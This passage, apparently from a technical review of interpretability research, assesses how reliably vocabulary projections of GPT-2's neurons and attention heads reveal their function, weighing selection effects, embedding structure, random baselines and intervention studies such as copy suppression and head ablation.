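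It also doesn't estimate how much the other factors matter or give a way to recognise a weight they dominate. A defender can reply that six neurons are few among the 3,072 in GPT-2 base's last layer, and that GPT-2 does nearly as well without a varying divisor. This is a fair point about entropy neurons, but the six were selected for study, so they aren't a count of all such neurons. The reply also doesn't apply to position, which GPT-2 needs to tell word orders apart.

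Token lists could easily include a warning for some of these weights. Stolfo and colleagues calculated the fraction of each value vector's length that lies along the 12 directions that GPT-2 base's output table most nearly ignores. Neurons with the largest fractions had the largest effects through LayerNorm. Anyone printing token lists could add this fraction without running the model. It would flag neuron 2378, but it could miss a neuron that turns off a head by writing along other directions.

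## Whether readable lists could arise from selection or from the embeddings alone

Adding a random vector to GPT-2's residual stream would promote some tokens more than others, and projecting the vector onto the vocabulary would show which ones (ignoring LayerNorm and later layers). A token list can therefore be accurate even for an untrained vector. But a reader who sees a theme in the list can't safely infer that training gave the weight a related function. Researchers may have selected lists that happened to look good, or the embedding matrix may place related words so close together that almost any vector promotes a group of them.

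### Choosing which lists to print

Dar and colleagues printed value-output lists for twelve of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads, which they say they chose by hand. If meaningless heads produced convincing lists 3% of the time, someone searching all 384 could still find twelve, so the printed lists can't show how common readable heads are. Molina's results are better evidence on that question because they cover every head in three layers of GPT-2 base.

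Each list contains only 50 of about 2.5 billion pairs, and those 50 are less independent than they look. If one input direction *u* and one output direction *v* dominate a head, its score for tokens *i* and *j* is roughly

> (e_i·*u*)(*v*·e_j)

The top pairs then combine a few tokens that score high on *u* with a few that score high on *v*. Five tokens from one group and ten from the other are enough to fill the list. Variants such as "women" and "Women" add near-duplicate pairs.

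Dar and colleagues also filtered some of the lists. Eight of the twelve leave out pairs of a token with itself. Another eight lists, all for heads or neurons of GPT-2 base and large, include only tokens that occur in IMDB film reviews. The second filter removes bits of code and other fragments, so the lists look cleaner than the raw projection.

Leaving out identical pairs can make a copying head look as if it had learned a relation. Suppose a head's value-output matrix is the identity, so that it copies whatever it attends to. Its table of token pairs is then EᵀE, which contains only the dot products between embeddings. In the four-word model, removing the identical pairs leaves "cat, dog" and "tax, law" at the top, with 0.9 each. The head's apparent pairing of animals with animals and government with government comes entirely from the embeddings.

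Some of the filtered lists could come from the embeddings alone. Head 13 in layer 14 pairs "broadcasting" with "broadcasters" and "lecture" with "lectures". The unfiltered list for a GPT-2 large head with a similar theme begins with "interviewer, interviewer" and "lectures, lectures". Such a head may still specialise in the media, because plain copying wouldn't favour that topic, but similarity between embeddings is enough to explain the relation within each pair. Applying the same filter to EᵀE would show how many of the printed pairs it accounts for. It is unlikely to account for "W, nesday" or "during, periods", where the two tokens aren't similar.

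For feed-forward neurons, Dar and colleagues say they printed random pairs from the 5% whose key and value lists overlap by at least 15%. All 15 neurons they printed for GPT-2 medium have some theme, if one counts the neuron for words that come after "for". If the draws were random, one can be 95% confident that at least 82% of the set is readable, which would be about 4,000 neurons, or 4% of the model's feed-forward neurons. The overlap rule may explain why Millidge and Black thought the published neurons were cherry-picked. It would also favour tightly grouped tokens, such as months, because two vectors that point roughly towards a tight group will both list most of it.

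The paper prints two different pairs of lists for layer 9, dimension 2771 of GPT-2 base. One pair contains "stimulate", "accelerate", "alleviate" and "enhance", and the other contains "weaknesses", "pitfalls", "scams" and "vulnerabilities". A neuron has only one key and one value, so at least one pair must be mislabelled. This error doesn't count against the method, but a reader can't tell from the paper which neuron to look up. Projecting the neuron's two vectors again would show whether either pair belongs to it.

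### The chance of sharing 15 tokens

Two random lists of 100 tokens share about 0.2 tokens on average (100 × 100/50,257), and the probability that they share 15 or more is about 2 in 10²⁴. Chance overlap would not produce even one such neuron among GPT-2 medium's 98,304, let alone about 4,900.

But this calculation treats each token as an independent draw, which is unrealistic when related tokens have similar embeddings. To see how much this matters, suppose the vocabulary consists of equal-sized groups of tokens that always enter a list together, and that each list is a random selection of groups.

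| Tokens in each group | Average number of shared tokens | Chance of sharing at least 15 | Expected number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 in 10²⁴ | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 975 |

The average stays the same in every row, but with groups of 20, a single shared group is enough to pass the threshold. Groups of that size are plausible, since the months alone, with their abbreviations and the versions with and without a space, come to several dozen tokens.

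The model's figure is still well below 4,900, but it isn't an estimate for GPT-2, whose groups vary in size and have no sharp boundaries. Some groups may rank high for many different vectors, which would also raise the average. Dar and colleagues' shuffled pairs are a better guide, because they keep whatever overlap GPT-2's embeddings produce. Matched pairs overlapped more than shuffled ones, so the embeddings alone don't explain the relation between keys and values.

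### Which claims had a control

Shuffling tests whether two weights are related, but it can't test whether a list is unusually readable, because the lists themselves don't change. For that, one needs lists from random directions, mixed in with the real ones so that the reader doesn't know which is which. These are the controls that Dar and colleagues used in GPT-2:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| Keys share tokens with their own values, and subheads with their partners | pairs shuffled within a layer |
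| The lists of active weights cover the hidden state's top tokens | a hidden state chosen at random |
| The token pairs of heads have themes | none |
| The token lists of neurons have themes | none |
| Seed words lead to weights on the same topic | none |

The claims that a computer can check by counting had controls, but those that depend on a person seeing a theme did not.

Geva and colleagues' random vectors provide a partial baseline for feed-forward values. Avrahamy and colleagues also had a random baseline for ROTATE, though in other models. Attention heads still lack a baseline, since Millidge and Black gave no count for random matrices and Dar and colleagues don't report trying any.

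Independent random numbers are also a fairly weak control, because a layer's real value vectors may be concentrated in a part of the residual stream where the embeddings happen to be well organised, and independent random numbers would mostly miss that part. A harder test would use random weighted sums of the layer's own value vectors, which would keep the layer's preferred directions but wouldn't correspond to any neuron. If people found these sums as readable as the neurons, there would be no special reason to read individual neurons. Geva and colleagues' results for whole layers hint that the neurons would be more readable, since a layer's output is also a weighted sum of its value vectors and was less readable once they set aside stop words and punctuation. But the test isn't quite the same, because the weights in a layer's output depend on the input text and aren't random.

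### Themes in the embedding matrix itself

The four-word model is an extreme case in which the embeddings alone make the lists readable. The top two words are "cat" and "dog" for any vector whose first coordinate is larger, and "tax" and "law" for any vector whose second coordinate is larger. They therefore share a theme unless the coordinates are equal, whereas two words drawn at random would share one only a third of the time. A readable list in this model shows only which coordinate is larger.

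GPT-2's stream has hundreds of dimensions, so random vectors don't produce themes nearly as reliably. What they do produce depends on how evenly the embeddings are spread. Embeddings spread equally in all directions, or isotropic ones, would satisfy

> EEᵀ = αI

for some number α. Dar and colleagues cite Ethayarajh (2019) and several later papers as showing that real embedding matrices are not isotropic. To see what this does to a token list, one can decompose E into singular directions, where each *a* is a direction in the stream and each *b* assigns a score to every token:

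> E = σ₁a₁ᵀb₁ + σ₂a₂ᵀb₂ + …

Projecting a random vector *r* then gives

> *r*E = σ₁(*r*·a₁)b₁ + σ₂(*r*·a₂)b₂ + …

The dot products *r*·a₁, *r*·a₂ and so on are all about the same size on average, so the directions with the largest σ contribute most to the scores. If the token scores for those directions have themes, the themes will also appear in the lists of vectors unrelated to them.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked at such directions in three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method decomposes the output matrix, which is the counterpart of GPT-2's E, and lists the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions. It uses no neurons, no attention heads and no text, and many of the directions have obvious themes:

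- In Gemma, one direction collects English words in the spelling of old books, with a long s that looks like an f. Others collect French plural adjectives, or adverbs such as "Ironically", "obviously" and "inevitably".
- In GPT-OSS, the first direction consists of punctuation and very common words. Later ones include software terms ("Arguments", "Dependencies", "Errors") and numbers.
- In Qwen, several directions consist of Korean characters.

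The singular values are spread unevenly. The first is 5.9 times the second in Qwen, 3.8 times in Gemma and 1.9 times in GPT-OSS.

Miyashita scored each direction by the average cosine similarity between the output vectors of its top 20 tokens. This score is a poor guide to readability, since the numbers in GPT-OSS score 0.28 while a direction with category nouns such as "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries" scores only 0.10. Miyashita also claims much more than the evidence supports in places, for instance by inferring each company's approach to its training data from these directions. But the token lists are enough to show that an output matrix can supply a theme by itself.

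None of the three models is GPT-2, and the paper doesn't count how many directions people would find readable. A weight could also overlap with a leading direction of E because it really does promote the tokens in its list. A weight that promotes French adjectives has to point towards their embeddings, so if Gemma has a neuron for them, its value might well resemble the French direction. The overlap is therefore a reason for caution about a list, but doesn't show that the list is wrong. One could remove the first few directions from E, project the weight again and check whether the list keeps its theme.

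### Under-trained tokens

Some groups of tokens have similar embeddings without having anything to do with each other in meaning. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gets its vocabulary separately from the model's training, often from different text. Some of its tokens then hardly ever occur when the model trains. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain why their embeddings end up pointing in similar directions. At each training step, a token that isn't the correct answer has its output vector changed by roughly

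> −η*px*

where *x* is the final stream vector after LayerNorm, *p* is the probability the model gave the token, and η is a small constant. Common tokens also get pulled towards *x* whenever they are the correct answer. Under-trained tokens almost never are, so training mostly pushes them away from the average *x*, all in much the same direction. GPT-2 uses one table for input and output, so this affects every projection.

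To find under-trained tokens, Land and Bartolo averaged the output vectors of some tokens known to be untrained, such as bytes that never occur in valid text. In models with a single embedding table, they then took the 2% of the vocabulary closest to that average and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. They confirmed 49 of 999 candidates in GPT-2 medium and 67 of 999 in XL. Many were pieces of usernames, such as "TheNitrome" and "RandomRedditor". The 2% cut-off probably missed few under-trained tokens, because when they tested every token in another model, OLMo, 175 of the 191 they found were within the cut-off.

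Forty-nine tokens are about a thousandth of the vocabulary, so a random list of 100 tokens would include one of them about 10% of the time. But when token embeddings share a direction, their scores rise and fall together, so a vector pointing in that direction could have dozens of these tokens in its list. Two such vectors would easily pass a 15% overlap test without any shared meaning. Shuffling pairs within a layer guards against this if many vectors in the layer point in that direction, but the 5% of neurons with high overlap were not checked against a shuffled count.

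Several odd tokens in Dar and colleagues' lists look like candidates for under-trained tokens. "#PsyNetMessage" appears in the list of a layer-16 neuron in GPT-2 medium, among words for alarms, batteries and circuits. "#SpaceEngineers" appears in at least four lists of changes from sentiment fine-tuning in GPT-2 base, each time at the opposite end from words of praise such as "wonderful". If fine-tuning moves a vector towards words that reviewers use a lot, rarely used tokens like this one could end up at the other end without having any connection with sentiment.

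Land and Bartolo's published examples for GPT-2 include neither token, so neither is confirmed as under-trained. The evidence is stronger for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which appears in one of the lists of prepositions. Land and Bartolo confirmed that "InstoreAndOnline" is under-trained in GPT-2 medium. It is probably left over from building the longer token, since byte pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces of a merge. In such cases, the longer token is sometimes under-trained too. One could check all three tokens by comparing their embeddings with those of the unused bytes and then running the repetition prompts. Until someone does, readers would be wise to ignore them when looking for a theme.

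### Networks with random weights

A direct way to test whether a reading reflects training is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with these variants:

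- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained input and output tables left in place
- a trained model that received fresh random numbers for every token, so that a word never had the same embedding twice

For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen directions, using examples of text that activated them. It then tried to identify, from the descriptions, which marked tokens activated each direction. In many settings, the scores for the randomised networks were close to those for the trained ones. The gap was wider in small models than in large ones. Only the variant with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance.

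However, the directions in the randomised networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in the trained networks became less tied to specific tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high describability score doesn't show that a method has found something the network learned. One explanation they consider is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves.

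This can't carry over directly to reading GPT-2's weights, because projecting a weight doesn't involve running text through the model. If the embeddings were random too, related words would not be expected to lie close together, and themes should be rare. A test with random embeddings would therefore be too easy for token lists to pass. A useful test would keep the trained embeddings and randomise everything else. For feed-forward values, this is nearly the same as Geva and colleagues' random baseline, which GPT-2 base's values beat. For the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium, someone would have to multiply random value and output matrices, project the product with the trained E, and pick the best twelve lists by hand, as Dar and colleagues did with the real heads.

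Avrahamy and colleagues measured the vocabulary kurtosis of neurons during the pretraining of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with published training snapshots. Kurtosis rose sharply early on, and the high values were concentrated in the middle and final layers. They take this to mean that high kurtosis is learned and not an artifact. The rise alone doesn't establish that the neurons changed, because the output table was also training and could have become more clustered. But every layer is projected through the same table, so the table can't easily explain why some layers ended up with higher kurtosis than others. The neurons in those layers must have come to point in more selective directions, though kurtosis doesn't measure whether the tokens they select have anything in common.

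## Whether a token list predicts what the weight does in a running model

Anyone who reads the months neuron's list and concludes that the neuron helps GPT-2 predict months has made a claim about how the model behaves on text. Evidence for such a claim comes in three grades:

- By construction: the neuron writes in a direction that raises the scores of the listed tokens whenever it fires, LayerNorm and later layers aside. Computing the list is enough to establish this.
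- By correlation: on real text, the neuron fires where months come next.
- By intervention: removing the neuron, or changing how strongly it fires, changes the model's predictions of months.

Most of the lists that Dar and colleagues printed are supported only by how they were constructed. Dar and colleagues also found that the lists of active weights overlap with the hidden state, but this correlation concerns weights in general, not the theme of any particular neuron or head. Avrahamy and colleagues intervened by deleting ROTATE's channels, but in newer models than GPT-2. Other researchers have tested specific readings in GPT-2.

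### A head that suppresses copying

The most thorough of these tests concerns head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 base. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue that this head mainly stops the model from repeating words. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

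If this is right, the head's value-output table should have very low scores on its diagonal, which shows how attending to each token affects that token's own score. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose scores the head would lower most. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of", "that" and "the".

The query-key table should show that a predicted token attends to the same token in the text. McDougall and colleagues tested this with the output table E for the current position, because the stream there contains a prediction. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match among all possible earlier tokens was the token itself. The match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with a representation of the current input token. The head therefore seems to respond to what the model is about to output rather than what it has just read. In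 GPT-2, a single token list isn't enough to tell these two apart.

They could make it because they represented each input token by what they call its effective embedding, the output of the first feed-forward layer when it receives only that token, instead of the raw embedding. GPT-2 base apparently relies more on the effective embedding. Subtracting the raw embedding from the stream after the first feed-forward layer slightly lowered the model's loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. The result therefore supports reading heads in terms of tokens, but with a different input embedding table from the one Dar and colleagues used.

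A list of the head's 50 highest-scoring pairs, like those Dar and colleagues printed, would not have shown its function. The relevant scores are the lowest in the table, and they belong to pairs of a token with itself, which Dar and colleagues left out of most of their lists.

The reading was nearly as accurate on real text as in the weights. McDougall and colleagues looked at cases where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.2% of them, that token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Often the most suppressed token was a close relative of the attended one, as when attending to "prisons" suppressed "prison" most.

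### How much of the head's effect the reading explains

To find out whether the head does much else, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything except copy suppression:

1. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the score of that same token.
2. They did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. For the rest, they replaced the head's output with its average.

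They measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If *D*₁ is the average divergence from the intact model after this partial deletion, and *D*₂ the divergence after replacing the head's entire direct contribution to the logits with its average, then

> share of the effect explained = 1 − *D*₁/*D*₂

The result was 76.9%, which is unusually strong for a reading of weights because it covers general web text and not only prompts chosen to bring out the behaviour. But several of their other results make it less impressive.

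The partial deletion left the head's attention to the remaining tokens unchanged, so it didn't test whether the query-key reading predicts how strongly the head attends. In a separate test, McDougall and colleagues left the head's output alone and recalculated its attention to each earlier token from the amount of that token's embedding in the current stream. This explained only 25% of the effect, rising to 61% when they included related tokens, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The weights predict what the head does to a token it attends to better than they predict where it attends. Something in the stream other than the predicted token's embedding also directs the head's attention, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents.

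The procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although none scored as high as this one. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of this head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases were counted separately instead of cancelling out. The head raised the loss on individual tokens almost as often as it lowered it.

Still, the claim about this head has all three grades of evidence, though nobody picked the head out of GPT-2's 144 by its token list alone. Earlier research had already found that it lowers the correct answer's logit on one narrow task.

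### A neuron for "an"

GPT-2 has to predict "a" or "an" before it has produced the word that follows. Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 large helps it predict "an".

Researchers found this neuron with a prompt in which someone picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs "the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 large gives "an" a probability of 64% as the next word. If the second tree is a lemon tree, the model predicts "a". They ran the lemon version while setting one neuron at a time to its activation from the apple version. Doing this for neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the change in the gap between the scores of "an" and "a". Doing it for the whole feed-forward layer recovered 49%.

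They then looked at the neuron's weights and found that its value vector has a much larger dot product with the embedding of "an" than with those of most other tokens. Other tokens with high dot products include "An", with and without a leading space. No other neuron in the model has as large a dot product with "an".

The neuron's activity agreed with this reading on a sample of about 10 million tokens. The more strongly it fired, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. Some of this is expected, because firing raises the score of "an". In a large dataset, the neuron's strongest activations also came just before an actual "an" in the text. This evidence is more independent, because the neuron can't affect the text.

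So far, the list had only confirmed what the prompt had already suggested. The researchers also tried the opposite order, choosing neurons by their weights and then testing them on text. One was neuron 1921 in layer 28, which stood out for "though". Its activity did not reliably indicate whether the model would predict "though", because the neuron also promotes "however". Both words score high in its projection, so the mistake came from looking at one token instead of the whole list.

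A stricter search looked for pairs in which the neuron favoured the token far more than any other token, and no other neuron favoured that token nearly as much. The best match was neuron 4142 in layer 33 with the token "i". In all five of the best pairs, the neuron's activity correlated strongly with the model's prediction. This is a fairer test of reading weights, since the hypothesis came from the weights. But these are the five clearest cases among 184,320 neurons, and a neuron with a broad or mixed list might do worse. The only evidence from an intervention is for the "an" neuron, and it comes from one pair of prompts.

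### Turning neurons up to reduce toxicity

Geva and colleagues intervened on neurons they had chosen only by their token lists. They first used 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text to check how feed-forward layers change the top prediction in a 24-layer GPT-2. For each layer, they took the ten neurons that contributed most to its output and looked at how much each raised or lowered a token's score.

When a layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place for good, the largest boost that token got from any of the ten neurons averaged 8.5. For tokens that a layer pushed out of first place, the largest boost averaged 4.0. Ten random neurons from the same layer gave boosts of at most 0.2 on average. The pushed-out tokens had an average score close to zero across the ten neurons, so they seem to have lost their place mainly because other tokens rose. Geva and colleagues concluded that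 these layers work mostly by promoting tokens, and reasoned that strengthening neurons that promote harmless tokens could make the model's text less toxic.

They searched the top 30 tokens of the value vectors for words such as "safe" and "peace", and picked ten vectors in under five minutes. One list included "peaceful, stable, healthy, calm, trustworthy", and another consisted mostly of forms of "thank" and "apologise". They then fixed the activations of the corresponding ten neurons at 3 for every input and had GPT-2 write 20-token continuations of 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. The Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rated the toxicity of the continuations.

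The cost shows up in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, for which lower is better.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten random neurons with non-toxic lists | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Blocking a list of banned words | 46.9% | not given |

Self-debiasing, an earlier method, lowers the probability of words the model would favour if asked for toxic text. The hand-picked neurons reduced toxicity more but raised perplexity by about 17%, compared with 10% for self-debiasing.

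The random neurons are the most useful comparison. Geva and colleagues drew them from neurons whose top tokens the Perspective API had rated as clearly non-toxic, so their lists were harmless but not about safety or politeness. Turning up these neurons had little effect on toxicity, so the reduction depended on what the lists contained, not just on disturbing ten neurons. However, the comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the random neurons disturbed the model less, as measured by perplexity.

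This intervention shows that the value lists predict what the neurons do when someone forces them to fire. That result nearly follows from how the lists are made, because a model constantly pushed towards "thanks" and "safe" should produce less abuse. The experiment bypassed the neurons' keys, so it can't show when the neurons normally fire or whether they normally keep GPT-2's output polite. Testing their normal effect on politeness would require removing them and checking whether toxicity rises.

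### Scoring heads for known relations

The copy-suppression head and the "an" neuron are individual cases, but Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested readings of every attention head in six models, including GPT-2 XL. They started with relations, such as a country and its capital or an adjective and its comparative, and asked which heads implement each one.

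For each relation, they collected pairs of single tokens, such as "Chile" and "Santiago". A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs for which the second token is near the top of the first token's row in the head's value-output table:

> score = (pairs whose second token is among the top k in the first token's row) / (all pairs)

For GPT-2 XL, k was 10 for most relations and 1 for copying. They counted a head as implementing a relation if its score was at least 15%. With GPT-2's vocabulary, they could use 43 pairs of countries and capitals, so a head needed to match only seven pairs to meet the threshold. Like McDougall and colleagues, they put the input tokens through the first feed-forward layer before applying the head.

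A threshold of 15% sounds lenient, but a random matrix rarely reaches it. Elhelo and Geva replaced all 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL with random matrices whose entries had the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones in each layer. Only 5 of these counted as implementing any relation, compared with 250 of the real heads. In the other five models, no random matrix did. Similarity between embeddings therefore explains few of the matches. (The random matrices weren't products of two thin matrices, as a real head's are, so the control isn't exact.)

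They also scored the heads on text. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's output at the last word, and checked whether "London" was among its top tokens. Then they correlated these scores across heads with the scores from weights alone, once with the head's normal attention and once with the head attending only to the word in question.

| Relation in GPT-2 XL | Attending only to the word | Normal attention |
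|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Product to company | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Copying a name | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Word to last letter | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The low figures for last letters matter little, because no head in GPT-2 XL scored above 0.05 for that relation.

When a head attends only to the word, its output is W_VO applied to the residual stream at that word. Much of the agreement therefore follows by construction, but not all of it, because the stream has passed through many layers and might no longer resemble the token. The high correlations show that the stream keeps enough of the token for the reading to work, at least in the middle and upper layers, where most of these heads are.

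The drop under normal attention occurs because W_VO shows what a head would write if it attended to a word, but not whether it attends to that word. Based on its weights, head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 base scores 0.88 for copying names. It copied only 23% of the names on the prompt about a document, but 92% on a prompt that listed names followed by their copies. Someone who tested this head only on the first prompt might have rejected a correct reading of its weights.

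### Removing the heads

Elhelo and Geva then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero and tested the model on questions that need that relation, such as "The capital of Chile is". For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads, and they also measured the model's accuracy on questions about other relations. The table shows seven of the ten relations they tested in GPT-2 XL. A dash means no suitable control task was available.

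| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after removing the relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Product to company | 73 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.41 |
| Year to next year | 54 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.71, 0.45 |
| Object to category | 99 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.41 |
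| Noun to pronoun | 27 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72, 0.69 |
| Copying | 150 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | – |
| Word to first letter | 62 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04, 0.15 |

Removing 38 heads, or 3% of the total, left the model unable to name any capitals but didn't affect the control task, as one would hope if the reading of those heads were correct. The result for companies is nearly as clear. For categories and years, accuracy on the control task also fell a lot, so the chosen heads must affect other tasks too. The test of first letters shows little either way, because GPT-2 XL could rarely do the task even before any heads were removed.

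The control tasks are more informative than the random heads. Relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, while the random heads could come from any layer, including early ones that may matter less to the answer, so part of the difference could be due to their position in the model. Position can't explain why the capitals task failed and the control task didn't.

These interventions support claims about groups of heads, but the evidence for an individual head is usually only correlational. Removing one head at a time might not settle what that head does, because later components can compensate. McDougall and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 base when they removed three heads that copy a name into the answer. The copy-suppression head and a similar head in the last layer then had less copying to suppress, so they suppressed the name less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation.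 Other heads started to copy the name. A small effect from deleting one weight is therefore weak evidence that its token list is wrong.

### Heads that remain unexplained

Elhelo and Geva matched 250 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL to a relation. The other 950, or 79%, fit none of the relations they tried, though many of them could implement a relation that wasn't tested. Of the matched heads, 38% implement relations from more than one category, such as knowledge and grammar, so a single label would often be incomplete.

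To cover more heads, Elhelo and Geva dropped the predefined relations. For each head, they found the 30 tokens whose embeddings lengthen by the largest factor when multiplied by W_VO and, for each of those tokens, the five tokens that the head would promote most. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe any pattern or to answer that there was none. One head in GPT-2 XL connects terms from science fiction and fantasy, such as "Jedi" with "lightsaber" and "Klingon" with "starship".

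These pairs are almost entirely different from the ones that Dar and colleagues' method would list, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.01 between the two sets in GPT-2 XL. Elhelo and Geva point out that tokens with long embeddings tend to get the highest scores in a table. Because the two methods disagree so much, the 50 top pairs can't be a reliable sample of what a head does, whichever method describes heads better.

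GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B combined. The rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers.

The 62% is probably too high. Five graduate students checked 272 heads, counting a pattern only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 rows. GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases, and 87% of its mistakes were patterns the students couldn't see. If the sample is representative, GPT-4o reported a pattern that wasn't there in about 17% of all heads and missed one in about 3%, so the true share would be roughly 47%.

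Heads whose token lists show no pattern may still matter to the model, as the entropy neurons do in feed-forward layers. The descriptions of the other heads have weaker support than the predefined relations, because the students compared them with the token lists, not with what the heads do on text.

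## What sentiment fine-tuning changed in GPT-2's weights

People usually notice a theme in a pretrained weight's token list only after they have seen the list. Fine-tuning allows a fairer test because the reader knows beforehand what the extra training was for. For example, a reader could predict that training GPT-2 to sort film reviews by sentiment would change its weights in directions that decode to words of praise and criticism.

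### Subtracting the old weights from the new

Dar and colleagues trained layers 9, 10 and 11 of GPT-2 base on IMDB film reviews, together with a new classification head that gives one score for "positive" and one for "negative". They then projected the difference between each weight vector before and after training onto the vocabulary.

The subtraction matters because projection is linear. If Δ*w* is the difference vector, then

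> *w*_new E = *w*_old E + Δ*w*E

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the original weight would dominate the fine-tuned weight's token list, and a neuron that decoded to months would still decode to months. The list for Δ*w*E shows only the change. Fine-tuning did not update the embedding matrix, so the same matrix decodes both the old and new weights.

Dar and colleagues printed two lists of tokens for each difference, one for Δ*w* and one for −Δ*w*. The second list contains the tokens that score lowest for Δ*w*. For a feed-forward key, tokens in the first list excite the neuron more than they did before fine-tuning, and tokens in the second excite it less. A drop in a neuron's sensitivity to praise is as much a part of what the model learned about reviews as a rise, and a reader who looked only at the first list would miss it.

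Dar and colleagues drew four difference vectors at random for each type of weight in each of the three layers, 72 in all. They counted a vector as "good" if it seemed, on inspection, to contain a relevant pattern. The table gives the counts from their 2022 appendix.

| Weight | Relation to the residual stream | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward keys | reads | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
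| Query subheads (W_Q) | reads | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Key subheads (W_K) | reads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 12 |
| Value subheads (W_V) | reads | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Feed-forward values | writes | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 12 |
| Output subheads (W_O) | writes | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 12 |

In total, 41 of 48 vectors were good for the reading weights and 0 of 24 for the writing weights. A single cell is weak evidence, since four out of four is compatible with a true share of under 50%. But if good vectors were equally common in both groups, the chance of a split this extreme in the totals would be less than one in a trillion, assuming that the vectors are independent, which the lists show is not quite true.

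The zeros are also the closest thing to a control in Dar and colleagues' work on themes. The same people read lists from the same embedding matrix and found no themes for a third of the vectors. If GPT-2's embeddings turned almost any vector into a plausible theme, the writing weights should have had themes too. The judges knew which weights they were looking at, but they called the result curious, so wishful reading is a poor explanation for it.

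### Praise, criticism and paperwork

These are extracts from six of the 41 good vectors. Many of the lists also contain a lot of swearing, which the extracts leave out.

| Weight | Top tokens of the difference | Top tokens of its negative |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward key, layer 9 | amazing, enjoyable, cinematic, masterpiece | Procedures, Registrar, Regulatory, Payments |
| Feed-forward key, layer 9 | incompetence, useless, pointless, garbage | versatile, richness, inspiring, unparalleled |
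| Feed-forward key, layer 10 | imagination, nostalgia, Kubrick, cinematic | withdrew, testified, #Commerce, repaired |
| Query subhead, layer 11 | #Federal, Payments, Regulatory, Regulation | storytelling, masterpiece, realism, Kubrick |
| Key subhead, layer 9 | Then, Unfortunately, Luckily, Meanwhile | any, currently, significant, specific |
| Value subhead, layer 11 | Provision, Securities, Regulatory, Policy | alot, awesome, hilarious, yeah |

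Dar and colleagues describe the lists as words that express sentiment about a film. That fits the second row, which has criticism at one end and something like praise at the other. In most of the other rows, only one end relates to films. The opposite end has the vocabulary of public administration, often mixed with word fragments and leftover code. Some of the fragments may be under-trained tokens. By a rough count, five of the twelve feed-forward keys contrast criticism with praise or warmth, while seven contrast film talk or praise with administrative vocabulary.

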